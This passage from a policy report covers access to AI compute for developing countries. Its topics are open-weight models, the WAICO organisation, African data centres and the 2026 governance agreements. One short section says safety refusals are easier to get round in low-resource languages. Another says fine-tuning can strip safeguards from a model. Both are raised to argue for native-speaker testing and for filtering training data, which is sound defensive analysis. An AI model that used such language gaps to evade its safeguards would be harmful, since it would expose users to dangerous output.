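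The largest open models need much more. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the business magazine MITSMR Middle East. At four bits each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes. A ministry with a 100-megabit-per-second connection could download that in about 31 hours. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need at least 18, which in practice means three eight-chip servers. Renting those servers would cost roughly $44,000 to $53,000 a month at $2.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, the world price that India's electronics minister quoted. A national ministry could probably afford that, but most university departments could not.

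How much a country gains from open weights therefore depends on which chips it has. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, whose work Gomes cites, use "Compute North" for countries whose public clouds have chips suited to training, "Compute South" for those with chips suited only to running models, and "Compute Desert" for those with no GPUs. Countries in the Compute South gain most, because they can run models they could not have trained. A government in the Compute Desert has to use a small model or rent machines abroad.

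A downloaded model doesn't update itself, so if researchers later find that it writes insecure code, the ministry using it has to fix or replace it. The ministry needs engineers to do this, as well as to adapt the model and keep it running. Developers usually publish the weights without the training data, so the ministry has to test the model to find out whether it makes mistakes in Amharic or avoids subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive.

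A local company can do some of this work for others, as Sarvam does in India through Token Factory. Sarvam's customers don't need their own chips, and they depend on an Indian company that could switch to another model if the Chinese ones stopped improving.

### Who joined the organisation

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the Shanghai AI conference in July 2025. The conference also released an action plan that described AI as "an international public good", according to Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). No country announced it was joining until the signing ceremony on 16 July 2026. The 29 signatories included ten African and twelve Asian countries, as well as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*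 (2026).

Eight more countries signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026): Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Added to the original 29, that makes 37, but the business news outlet Yicai (2026) reported that in November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. Either another government signed or the original 29 did not include China.

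The members have different reasons to want Chinese help. Leading American developers do not serve Iran, so it has few other sources of advanced AI. Kazakhstan also belongs to the American-led Pax Silica, so it can seek chips through that group and models from China. Brazil and Indonesia signed in July, four months before the United States tightened its chip licensing for both. Sudan first needs reliable electricity, which neither a free model nor membership in the Shanghai-based organization provides.

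WAICO is far from universal. Official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference that followed the signing (Shanghai Municipal Government, *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties*, 2026), so most of those present had not signed. The United States is not a member, so WAICO includes only one of the two main frontier AI states and could not by itself settle a limit that each would accept only if the other did.

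### What the members agreed to

The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). The organisation is meant to follow the purposes of the UN Charter, promote international cooperation on AI and its governance, and steer development in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Its objectives also include wider access to AI technologies and services, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by the RCC, an association of communications authorities from former Soviet states. The organisation's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make different systems work together and support open-source development.

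Neither the ministry nor the association mentions a budget, voting rules or governing bodies. They also don't mention any duty to supply a given amount of compute, test models for dangerous capabilities or limit training. The agreement may contain some of these terms. But an objective of increasing access does not entitle Laos to any compute, and it would be about as hard to enforce as the nuclear treaty's promise of the "fullest possible exchange". The ozone fund, by contrast, began with a fixed budget and a committee that rich countries could not control. Similar arrangements at WAICO would be much better evidence of access than its stated aims are.

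The speeches at the launch were more ambitious. President Xi Jinping said China was answering the call of the Global South. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", and Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said that WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). None of the three leaders promised compute in these remarks. Guterres was talking about participation, which the organisation can offer more quickly than chips. A say in technical standards would have some value for countries that other AI governance initiatives have left out, even if they received no data centres.

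Since July, members have mostly been completing the legal steps. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and the foreign ministry said China was the first country to do so. Russia's government accepted it on 18 November, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti (2026).

On 9 November the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China would work to get the organisation running and focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, Yicai reported. He did not list any compute, models or training that WAICO had already delivered. So far, the clearest evidence of access to Chinese AI is the models that Chinese companies have published, which are open to both members and non-members.

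WAICO could still become useful for safety. If its members accepted common testing rules and refused to buy models that failed, Chinese developers would have a commercial reason to pass and might show some restraint as a result. But China would have to let an organisation it founded and hosts obstruct sales of its own companies' products, and nothing in the ministry's description requires it to.

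### Why open weights weaken a conditional offer

Suppose the United States offered Tanzania subsidised use of a leading closed model in return for inspections of its data centres and a promise not to train large models. Tanzanian officials would compare the offer with what they could do using Kimi's free weights. The offer would be worth only the difference between the two, less the cost of running the open model. This difference is A in the joining condition set out earlier.

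Open weights also make a breach harder to punish, because nobody can take back a downloaded copy. A government could download a model before signing, collect the agreement's benefits for a few years, and still have the model after breaking the agreement.

Even a threat to withhold the next version would be weak, because a developer that publishes weights publishes them to everyone. It can't easily reward Laos for good behaviour and leave out Cambodia. It could write conditions into the licence, but it would have trouble enforcing them against a foreign ministry. China therefore gets less direct leverage over each recipient from open models than the United States gets from chip licences. It may gain influence in other ways, for instance if engineers in many countries build their systems around Chinese models and then want WAICO's technical standards to suit those systems.

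Open weights also mean that a state gives up less by promising not to train any model above 10²⁵ FLOP if it can download one that somebody else trained with more. The forgone capability, F, therefore falls along with A, and in some cases the state may be as willing to sign as before. But the promise then has much less effect on what the state can do with AI, because it limits only what the state trains at home. A recipient's promise would also have to cover the models it runs and adapts, which inspectors would find much harder to check than a large training run.

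### The falling cost of a given capability

Even without open weights, an offer of AI services would lose value quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost four hundredths of a cent, a 750-fold fall, whereas the 13-fold annual rate would give about 47-fold over 18 months. Earlier work by Epoch AI, which Gomes cites, found that prices were falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task and performance level.

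Suppose a donor promises a country AI services of a fixed quality, which cost $10 million in the first year. If costs fall 13-fold a year, the same services cost about $770,000 in the second year and $59,000 in the third. By then the country could easily pay for them itself, so threatening to withdraw them would give the donor little leverage. A promise of $10 million a year would hold its value better, since by the third year the money would buy 169 times as much computation. A recipient that expects to sign for a decade should therefore ask for a budget, or for access that keeps pace with the frontier, and be wary of an offer limited to a current model.

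Gomes warns against concluding that the compute gap will close by itself. The cost of running finished models is falling fastest, while the infrastructure for advanced training is still becoming more concentrated. Cheap access to a foreign model does not teach a country to train one or to adapt it to its own languages and laws. If the country uses the model through a foreign company's servers, its data go there too. Salaries and rural internet connections also make up much of the cost of a public service, and they do not get 13 times cheaper each year.

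### What is still scarce enough to trade

Frontier states can still offer things that a state can't download. How much each is worth depends on what the recipient needs it for.

| Offer | What a state can get without it | What the offer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Basic translation or a chatbot | A small open model on ordinary servers | Little |
| The newest closed models | An older or weaker open model | Capabilities that have yet to reach open models |
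| GPUs for running models | Rented chips, if it can pay | Lower cost and more local control |
| A cluster for frontier training | For most states, nothing comparable | A great deal, but a limit on capabilities would forbid its main use |
| Engineers and long-term support | Local companies and volunteers online | Often a great deal |

If open models were nine months behind the best closed ones, a clinic that transcribes patients' notes would barely notice, while a team defending a tax system might be at a serious disadvantage if attackers gained access to a newer model that the team could not get. Early access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first gave only to selected organisations, could therefore be valuable even if an open equivalent arrived within a year. But developers and frontier states have the most reason to refuse this kind of access, because the same model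 could help an attacker.

Chips are a better thing to trade, and open models can make them more valuable. A few dozen GPUs are of limited use to a ministry without a good model to run on them, but with a Chinese open model such as Kimi they could provide a national service. Chinese open weights may therefore make developing countries willing to give more in exchange for hardware, most of which is American. The United States has not made full use of this, because its export programme does not allow packages to include Chinese models.

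Open models could also become scarce again if Chinese developers stopped releasing them. Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed shows that a company can withhold its best model whenever it expects to earn more that way. But conditional access would regain its full value only if all the important developers, in China and elsewhere, did the same. Competition makes that unlikely for now, because a developer that is behind can win users by openly releasing the kind of model that the leader keeps closed.

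Hardware, staff and long-term support are therefore a better basis for a bargain than models alone. They also cost the donor more, and a recipient that gets them gradually has a reason to keep its promises for longer. The donor need not supply enough hardware for frontier training. Two dozen H100s running continuously at 40 per cent of peak speed would take over 300 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Whether restricting open models makes AI safer

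Gomes argues that restricting open models can make AI less safe if users have no supervised alternative. Some employees would use AI tools that their organisations had banned. Some governments would depend more on foreign cloud companies, and others would turn to suppliers outside Western regulation. In each case, people would keep using AI, but auditors could see less of it.

His evidence shows that people get around restrictions, but it shows less clearly that restricting open models would cause this shift. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Those tools include closed chatbots, so the survey is weak evidence about open weights. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, but publishing them was legal. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025,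 is a better example. American export controls did not stop a Chinese company from building a strong reasoning model and publishing it, so a ban on open release in the United States alone would have left users with another source.

This argument is strong against one country acting alone, or against trying to recall weights that are already public, but much weaker against a joint American and Chinese limit on future releases. If both governments stopped their companies from publishing models above some level of danger, users would have no comparable models to switch to, at least until developers elsewhere caught up.

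Gomes also considers combining restriction with subsidised access to monitored cloud services. He expects this to keep more users where auditors can see them, although people determined to avoid oversight would still leave. Access would then support restraint by giving users less reason to evade it. But he prefers to let weights circulate widely and rely on safeguards built into future chips.

The case against open release is that the developer permanently loses control over copies of the model that others hold. It cannot monitor those copies for misuse, block a customer, repair a fault or withdraw the model, as it could if it kept the model on its own servers. A frontier state that later agreed to limit dangerous models could restrict only those its companies had not yet published.

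Customers can also strip the safeguards from a closed model if its developer lets them fine-tune it, but the developer can withdraw that option from everyone at once. Gomes points out that the law does not cover such changes in either open or closed models. Under EU guidelines, those who modify a model take on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, and removing safeguards takes too little computing to qualify.

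Moonshot tried to build some restraint into the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material on cyberattacks from its training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement and still released a model that was far better at hacking than its predecessor.

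Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data should protect against misuse for longer than training the model to refuse. A model that has learned to refuse still contains the dangerous knowledge, and a little retraining can bring it out. If the knowledge is missing, a user has to find suitable data and train the model on it. This may be only a modest obstacle for hacking, because the skill overlaps with ordinary programming and much has been written about past attacks. Filtering may work better for subjects such as making pathogens, where general ability is less able to replace specialised knowledge.

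Moonshot's choice was a small, voluntary act of leader restraint, and everyone who downloads the model gets the filtered version without promising anything. The company could decide differently next time, and another developer could publish an unfiltered model. But a government could make such filtering a condition of publication. The rule would apply to the few companies able to train these models, and it would work without an agreement from the countries that use them.

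## Compute for African countries, and what access delivers once it arrives

A ministry that downloads a Chinese model still needs chips to run it. Most African governments have neither India's budget for public compute nor the Gulf states' money to buy in bulk, so they depend largely on private data centres and aid donors.

Individual developers have even less compute. According to ITWeb Brainstorm, 95 per cent of the members of Zindi, a network of African data scientists, work on laptops without GPUs or use Google Colab, which gives them online access to Google's machines. GSMA's *Bridging the new digital divide* puts the price of a GPU at 75 per cent of GDP per person in Kenya and 69 per cent in Senegal. In Kenya that would be about $1,500, the price of a good gaming card, and an H100 costs many times more. Lelapa AI, a South African company that builds tools for African languages, says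 the lack of local compute slows its work and wants public funding for regional centres.

### Cassava's data centres

Cassava Technologies, the company of the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, owns fibre networks and data centres across Africa. In March 2025 it promised that an "AI factory", Nvidia's term for a data centre designed for AI, would be running in South Africa by June, according to DCD's *Cassava Technologies brings Nvidia powered AI supercomputer to South Africa*. TechCentral reported that Cassava might spend up to $720 million on similar sites in South Africa, Egypt, Nigeria, Kenya and Morocco. But in May 2026 the first site, in Cape Town, was only about to open, according to ITWeb.

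| Date | GPUs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 3,000 in South Africa | Planned for June 2025 |
| November 2025 | 12,000 across five countries | Already bought, according to Masiyiwa |
| May 2026 | 12,000 to 13,000 across Africa | An "aspiration", according to the head of Cassava's South African business |
| June 2026 | About 1,984 in Cape Town | Installed, judging by a supercomputer ranking |

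The June figure is an inference from TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, which ranked the Cape Town machine 36th and listed it with 285,696 processor cores. A server of this kind normally holds eight Nvidia H200s with 132 cores each and two ordinary processors with 48 each, for a total of 1,152 cores. That implies 248 servers and 1,984 GPUs, about two-thirds of the number planned for Cape Town and a sixth of the number planned for the continent. Cassava has since added some capacity in Egypt, where it and Vodafone Egypt began renting GPUs to businesses and government bodies in September (Whitehead, 2026, *Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's First AI Factory*).

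It is unclear what Masiyiwa meant by "bought". *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI* (Popa, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that in November 2026 Cassava was talking to American and Middle Eastern investors about raising up to $1 billion, mostly for GPUs. The company may want far more than 12,000 GPUs, or it may have reserved the earlier chips without paying for them all. If the original $720 million was meant to cover 12,000 GPUs, each would cost about $60,000 including the site, and at that rate $1 billion would add nearly 17,000. That would more than double Africa's present stock, but the talks may not lead to a deal.

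Cassava does not publish a price list, according to viabandwidth, an online marketplace for GPU time. *The wheeling and dealing behind South Africa's AI factories*, a commentary on the University of Cape Town's website, puts the going rate for Nvidia chips in South Africa at $10 an hour. If that is right for an H200, it is more than three times the world price that India's electronics minister quoted for high-end chips, and about ten times what subsidised Indian users pay for an H100. Large customers presumably negotiate discounts.

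Even so, Bloomberg reported that the Cape Town site was already full. This is good evidence that customers in the region will pay for compute, but they could be banks and telephone companies rather than universities. Some charities get access through a funder instead. The Rockefeller Foundation (2025) arranged for several organisations it funds, in countries including Ethiopia, Liberia and Rwanda, to use Cassava's compute. If the foundation's support ends, a charity that has built a service this way will need another sponsor or enough income to pay commercial rates.

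The Cape Town machine is too small to raise much concern about frontier training. If its H200s ran at the sustained speed assumed earlier for an H100, which computes about as fast, the whole machine would take four years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. It would still be large enough to need a licence under the certification plan by Trager and colleagues.

### A university cluster and two UN projects

The University of Cape Town is building a much smaller, donor-funded cluster called the African Compute Initiative. The infrastructure grant is 71 million rand, or about $4.2 million, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects. The grant is part of AI4D, a £58 million programme funded by British and Canadian aid agencies. The university hopes to have about 100 users in the first year and 300 by the third, at five or more institutions. It has not published the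 number of GPUs, its prices or its allocation rules.

If an eight-GPU server costs $300,000 and the university spends half the grant on servers, it could buy roughly seven, with 56 GPUs in total. Running all year, they would supply about 490,000 GPU-hours, or 1,600 for each of 300 users. A researcher could adapt many small models with that allocation, and the total would cover about a fifth of the 2.5 million hours that the Kenyan technology executive Shikoh Gitau thinks Africa needs each year. A few dozen GPUs can therefore help researchers a lot, even though they would not visibly change Africa's share of world compute.

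Electricity, technicians and replacement chips for the University of Cape Town's AI cluster will cost money long after the university has spent the grant. The university plans solar panels that should generate 220 to 240 megawatt-hours a year, according to *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative*. On average, that would run two or three large GPU servers. The university will also study which African researchers get to use the cluster and what keeps others out, which could help later schemes avoid the same mistakes.

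In October 2026 the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the GSMA, the mobile operators' association, signed a partnership on African AI. *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that the partnership's stated priority was access to compute. UNDP knows which ministries and universities need machines, and the GSMA's members own networks and some data centres, so they could probably help more people use existing GPUs. But someone still has to own the GPUs and pay for their use, and a partnership can make that easier to arrange without committing anyone to do it.

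UNDP is also testing an alternative to the big cloud companies, offered by the DFINITY Foundation, a Swiss organisation. According to Sabin (2026), in *UN agency tests alternative to major cloud giants*, each of five governments was to propose a problem, and the partners would build an application for it. One possible project would use AI to analyse the scans of about 200,000 patients while keeping the data under government control. UNDP plans to judge the pilots on cost, ease of use and whether officials think they are worth expanding. These are sensible tests of the software, but UNDP would also need to check whether doctors found more disease or treated patients sooner.

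A lack of electricity, as well as a lack of money, can prevent a country from running a large data centre. According to SAIIA, Kenya suspended a billion-dollar data centre project in May 2026 because it would have used a third of the country's generating capacity. Even if a donor had supplied all the chips, there might not have been enough power to run them.

### Counting sovereign AI projects

CNAS, a Washington think tank, counted 185 sovereign AI projects worldwide by June 2026. To qualify, a project needs government backing, an explicit link to national strategic interests, and substantial public investment in domestic compute, models or data. Cassava's privately funded sites would probably not qualify on their own, so the count may leave out some of the compute that African customers can rent.

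Infrastructure accounts for 59 per cent of the projects, models for 32 per cent and data for 9 per cent. Infrastructure and model projects grew at similar rates until mid-2024. Since then governments have announced infrastructure projects much faster, with more in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. The number of models that countries are training from scratch has more than doubled since the end of 2024, but only to 21.

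CNAS labels projects as operational or in development but combines them in its totals, so the 185 includes systems that are not yet running. It also counts each project once, regardless of size. An operational cloud in Abu Dhabi has a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, while the University of Cape Town's cluster, still in development, has about a thousandth of that budget.

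Spending is much more concentrated than the number of projects suggests. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the investment that governments have disclosed, and the ten biggest spenders for about 90 per cent. These sums mix announced plans with signed contracts and money already spent, so the index is better evidence of what governments want to build than of what their researchers can use.

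### Whether the money mostly helps chip sellers

The development technology site ICTworks argues that sovereign AI is largely a way to sell GPUs. It points out that the idea's loudest advocate is Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who told a government summit in Dubai in 2024 that "every country needs sovereign AI". Governments then spend public money on Nvidia's chips and remain dependent on foreign technology. ICTworks adds that most countries have no hope of matching the leaders, since the four largest American cloud companies were expected to invest $690 billion in 2026.

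According to CNAS, Nvidia supplies chips to 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects, and American companies are partners in about half of all the projects. Tech Policy Press's *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* argues that a data centre owned by a local company can increase a country's AI capacity without giving the state more control. Cassava illustrates the problem, since Nvidia sells it chips and owns some of its shares.

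Dependence on one supplier also brings risks that have little to do with diplomacy. In November 2026, a board investigation at Nvidia cut the company's market value by hundreds of billions of dollars. Whitehead (2026) treated this as a warning for Africa in *Nvidia Investigation Highlights How Much Africa’s AI Build-Out Depends on One Supplier*. A lower share price does not stop deliveries, but if something else did, a buyer with one supplier would have few alternatives.

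SAIIA argues that countries should choose where independence matters most to them. They could pool compute regionally, support small open models and negotiate better terms as a group. South Africa already shares a state-owned supercomputing centre with its neighbours. CNAS similarly thinks most countries can manage their dependence but not end it.

The argument about scale is a good reason for a country not to try to match GPT-6, but it is a poor reason not to buy GPUs for a hospital. Two dozen H100s can run a very large open model, however much Amazon spends. A sale that enriches Nvidia can also benefit the buyer, just as a clinic may benefit from an expensive German scanner. Still, ICTworks is right to be suspicious of a vendor's advice on how many machines to buy. That suspicion is more justified where chips sit idle than where paying customers have taken up the capacity, as they reportedly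 have in Cape Town.

### Use, adapt or build

On 22 November 2026, the day before the Bridgetown summit, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on how countries can benefit from AI. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel described three main routes: a country can use existing systems, run or adapt open models, or build its own. The panel thinks the choice should depend on the problem, the available resources and national priorities, and that a country does not need a frontier model to benefit.

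These routes need very different amounts of compute. Adapting an open model with 8 billion parameters by training it further on 100 million tokens of Wolof would take about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. An H100 could do this in three and a half hours, for about $35 even at $10 an hour. A team would need many attempts, so the total bill might be a few thousand dollars. But it would first have to find tens of millions of words of good Wolof text, clear the rights and get speakers to check the results.

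The panel similarly thinks that data and the rules for managing them have the greatest value for reuse but currently attract the least investment. CNAS found that only 9 per cent of sovereign AI projects concern data, which is consistent with the panel's view, although CNAS counted projects rather than spending. Until the Wolof team has enough text to train on, a bigger cluster will mostly just speed up its training.

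The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports documented benefits from AI tools designed for specific tasks in health and agriculture. This is encouraging for countries that can afford only narrow systems, such as a tool that spots disease in cassava leaves. But success in selected applications does not show that a general grant of GPUs would produce similar benefits. The panel considers the effect of frontier models on economy-wide productivity still uncertain.

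Use remains uneven even though anyone with an internet connection can reach a free chatbot. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) reports that 28.8 per cent of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI between April and June 2026, compared with 16.2 per cent in the Global South. About two billion people, or 24 per cent of the world's population, were still offline, and more GPUs would not help them until they had a connection. For people who are online, language, price and usefulness may explain more of the gap than a shortage of chips.

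An earlier United Nations report divided AI capacity into "foundations", such as compute, data, models and skills, and "enablers", such as national strategies and international cooperation. A donor can ship some of the foundations but has to help people develop the rest over years. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said in July in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* that "the benefits land where institutions, skills and data already exist."

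In April 2026, South Africa's communications minister withdrew a draft national AI policy after at least six of its 67 academic references turned out to be fabricated. Officials had used generative AI to help write the policy and had not checked the references. They had access to AI but no routine for catching its mistakes. Richer governments have similar gaps. According to Boechat, 83 per cent of the mostly rich countries in the OECD have a body responsible for AI in the public sector, but only 39 per cent require a risk assessment before deployment.

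### Weaker protection in smaller languages

Models often perform much worse in languages with little digital text. The panel found large performance gaps in many under-represented languages, and Boechat reports that models do considerably worse in many African languages than in English or French. A health chatbot could therefore pass its tests in English but give a Hausa-speaking patient bad advice. The panel recommends testing a system with questions written by native speakers, including speakers of local dialects, before a public service relies on it.

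Users can also get around a model's safety protections more easily in some of these languages. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in another language. This leaves local users with less protection and gives attackers elsewhere a reason to translate their requests, so better safety training in Hausa or Zulu would also benefit people who speak neither language.

Developing countries can help frontier developers without giving up any capability. Speakers of their languages can write tests, try to break a model's protections and report what they find. A developer could pay for this work and agree not to release a model in a country until the model passes the tests. This would slightly limit the developer's deployment, which most of the access deals described so far have not done. But the limit would achieve little if people there could reach the same model through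 another country's servers.

According to Xinhua, the panel expects that countries that build local expertise on narrow or open models will avoid many AI risks, as long as frontier models have effective guardrails before and during deployment. Countries that receive compute cannot meet that condition themselves, because the guardrails depend on the developer and its government.

### What a measurable promise would specify

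A donor can deliver every GPU it promised and still provide little computing time. In a hypothetical case, a donor promises a region 1,000 GPUs for a year, which could in theory supply 8.76 million GPU-hours. If the GPUs arrive six months into the year, have power 80 per cent of the time, and have approved users for only 30 per cent of the hours they can run, users would receive about 1.05 million GPU-hours, or 12 per cent of the theoretical total.

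Computing speed is an even less reliable unit because it depends on the numerical precision used. One group of companies announced a South African AI cloud with 400 Nvidia B300s and a speed of 7.2 exaflops, or 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Tech.Africa's *400 NVIDIA GPUs to power a South African AI cloud* noted that they gave neither the precision nor an opening date. The figure is equivalent to 18 petaflops per chip, which matches Nvidia's peak rating for four-bit arithmetic. At the 16-bit precision often used in training, the cluster would be about an eighth as fast.

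GPU-hours are a better measure because they record what users received. The University of Chicago's *Value Delivered* page, for example, reports that the university's cluster delivered 810,100 GPU-hours in the year to date. The university acknowledges that its records show whether a job had a GPU but not which model. This matters because an hour on an old chip is worth far less than an hour on a new one. The university also counts the hours allocated to each job, so a researcher who reserved a GPU and left it idle would still add to the total. A serious access commitment would have to deal with both problems.

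| Promise | How it could disappoint | A version that others could check |
|---|---|---|
| A number of GPUs | They are old, late or idle | Hours of actual use a year, converted to H100s, from a fixed date |
| Affordable access | Only banks and large companies can pay | A maximum hourly price in local currency |
| Access for researchers | A few institutions take nearly everything | A minimum share for smaller users and a deadline for decisions on applications |
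| People trained | They finish a short course and change jobs | Staff still running or testing AI systems two years later |
| Models for local languages | Nobody has checked them | Minimum scores on accuracy and safety tests by native speakers |
| Long-term support | Money runs out after the launch | A funded end date, with a budget for power, repairs and new chips |

A donor might, for instance, promise universities in five East African countries 2 million H100-hours a year for five years at no more than $1 an hour. At a world price of $3, the subsidy would cost $4 million a year, although the South African price suggests the subsidy could be several times higher if the machines had to be local. About 380 H100s could supply those hours if users kept them busy 60 per cent of the time. That would give users nearly twice as much compute as the invented donor delivered with 1,000 GPUs.

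The difference affects whether a government should sign a bargain. In the joining condition used earlier, p is the chance that access arrives and A is its value. A donor that delivers all 1,000 GPUs can say that p was 100 per cent. But if users get only an eighth of the expected benefit, A falls from 10 to 1.25. Adding 2 for safety gives the recipient 3.25 against costs of 9, so the bargain leaves it worse off even though the donor kept its promise.

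The recipient could protect itself by tying its duties to compute hours delivered rather than machines shipped. If the donor supplied less than an agreed share of those hours, some duties would pause until other members had considered the case, much as under the ozone treaty. The regional GPU pools proposed at Bridgetown could include such a clause, although donors would reasonably want an exception for shortfalls the recipient caused, for instance by leaving applications unanswered for months.

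Donors should not have to guarantee every result. An aid agency can control the supply and price of compute, but it cannot make a hospital change how it treats patients. It would be fairer to hold donors accountable for compute hours, prices and support, and to use evidence from clinics and farms when deciding what to fund next. If donors had to guarantee results, they would choose only the projects most likely to succeed, and countries with weak institutions would get even less.

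As in India, records of hours could also help enforce a limit on training. A project that used all 2 million hours in a year would reach only 3 per cent of 10²⁶ FLOP, and an auditor could check the hours used without seeing patient records or the contents of a model. Recipients might object if the auditor worked for a foreign government, since the totals could reveal which ministry was building something new. They would have less reason to object if the auditor also checked whether the donor had delivered the promised hours.

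## What governments agreed in 2026, from New Delhi to Bridgetown

In the main AI agreements of 2026, governments did not accept an audit of that kind or promise one another a fixed number of compute hours. But 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues. Between February and November, governments and summit hosts issued four texts on access, restraint or both, none of them legally binding. In the same period, the UN held its first global dialogue on AI governance.

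### The starting point in 2024

In September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy. They promised to help developing countries with data, affordable compute and skills, and asked the secretary-general to suggest voluntary ways to finance this, so no government was obliged to pay yet. They also decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but set no limit on AI capabilities.

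In the same month, the UN advisory body found that 118 countries belonged to none of the seven main AI governance initiatives it examined, which included the OECD's AI principles and the declarations from the safety summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul. Only the seven members of the G7 belonged to all of them. The finding is about who takes part in talks, and a country could have joined every initiative without getting a single GPU. Including a country in talks costs much less than building a data centre, so governments have, unsurprisingly, made more progress on participation than on compute.

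### New Delhi

India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park. The summit's closing declaration had 88 endorsements in the first announcements, and more arrived later. The official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 90 countries, including the United States and China, as well as the European Union and the UN's fund for agricultural development. Twelve African countries endorsed the declaration. Nigeria, South Africa and Barbados are not on the list.

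Participants recognised that countries need affordable AI resources. They took note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is meant to promote access to basic AI resources and support local innovation. In diplomatic drafting, taking note of a document means acknowledging it without necessarily approving it, so the governments did not adopt the Charter. They also described it as voluntary and non-binding. The same is true of MAITRI, a platform for sharing compute that an Indian-led group proposed at the same summit.

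The declaration is about two pages long and uses the word "voluntary" ten times, which helps explain why the United States could endorse it. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the same summit that his government rejected global governance of AI.

The declaration places no restraint on the leaders in AI. Its passage on secure and trusted AI supports voluntary measures led by industry, technical solutions and policies that "enable innovation". It also welcomes a shared collection of testing tools and benchmarks, which could help a regulator in Dhaka, but it doesn't mention frontier models.

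The New Delhi summit is probably the year's best evidence that access can displace restraint as the subject of an agreement. In Seoul in May 2024, 27 governments and the EU said they would work on thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe, and they hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit. Governments agreed no thresholds at that summit, held in Paris in February 2025. By New Delhi, this first step towards restraint by the leaders in AI was off the agenda, while the provisions on access had grown.

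This does not show that access to compute displaced restraint from the agenda, though. The American administration that took office in January 2025 opposed international limits on principle, and would very likely have refused thresholds even if nobody had mentioned compute. Restraint was also under discussion again within seven months, in a different group of countries.

### Geneva and the summer's other meetings

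The first Global Dialogue, in Geneva in July, produced no agreement for governments to sign. The General Assembly had designed it to end with a summary by its co-chairs. The Dialogue's main achievement was attendance. allAfrica reported that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI.

That can't be literally true, since every UN member could take part when the General Assembly passed two resolutions on AI in 2024. Guterres presumably meant dedicated talks on governance. His figure of 111 counts attendance, while the advisory body's 118 counts membership, but the two are close enough that the Dialogue probably reached most of the countries that earlier initiatives had left out.

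Governments at the Geneva Dialogue can ask for compute, or for limits on frontier developers, but nobody has to agree. Rebecca Finlay, who co-led the Dialogue's work on safe and secure AI, argued afterwards that a roadmap for addressing the risks already existed (Finlay, 2026, *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*). If so, the lack of anyone with both the authority and the will to enforce it is a bigger obstacle than a shortage of ideas.

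Smaller groups agreed to little more that summer. France invited India, Kenya, South Korea and Brazil, among others, to the G7 summit in Evian. Talks there covered supply chains, sharing incident reports and AI infrastructure, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The leaders adopted nine declarations but left out the Hiroshima process, the G7's voluntary reporting scheme for AI developers, which officials had updated just that May.

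### The September call for control

On 21 September the leaders of Norway and Finland, with the support of other governments, published a firmer text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before they deploy a frontier model, and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess it. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

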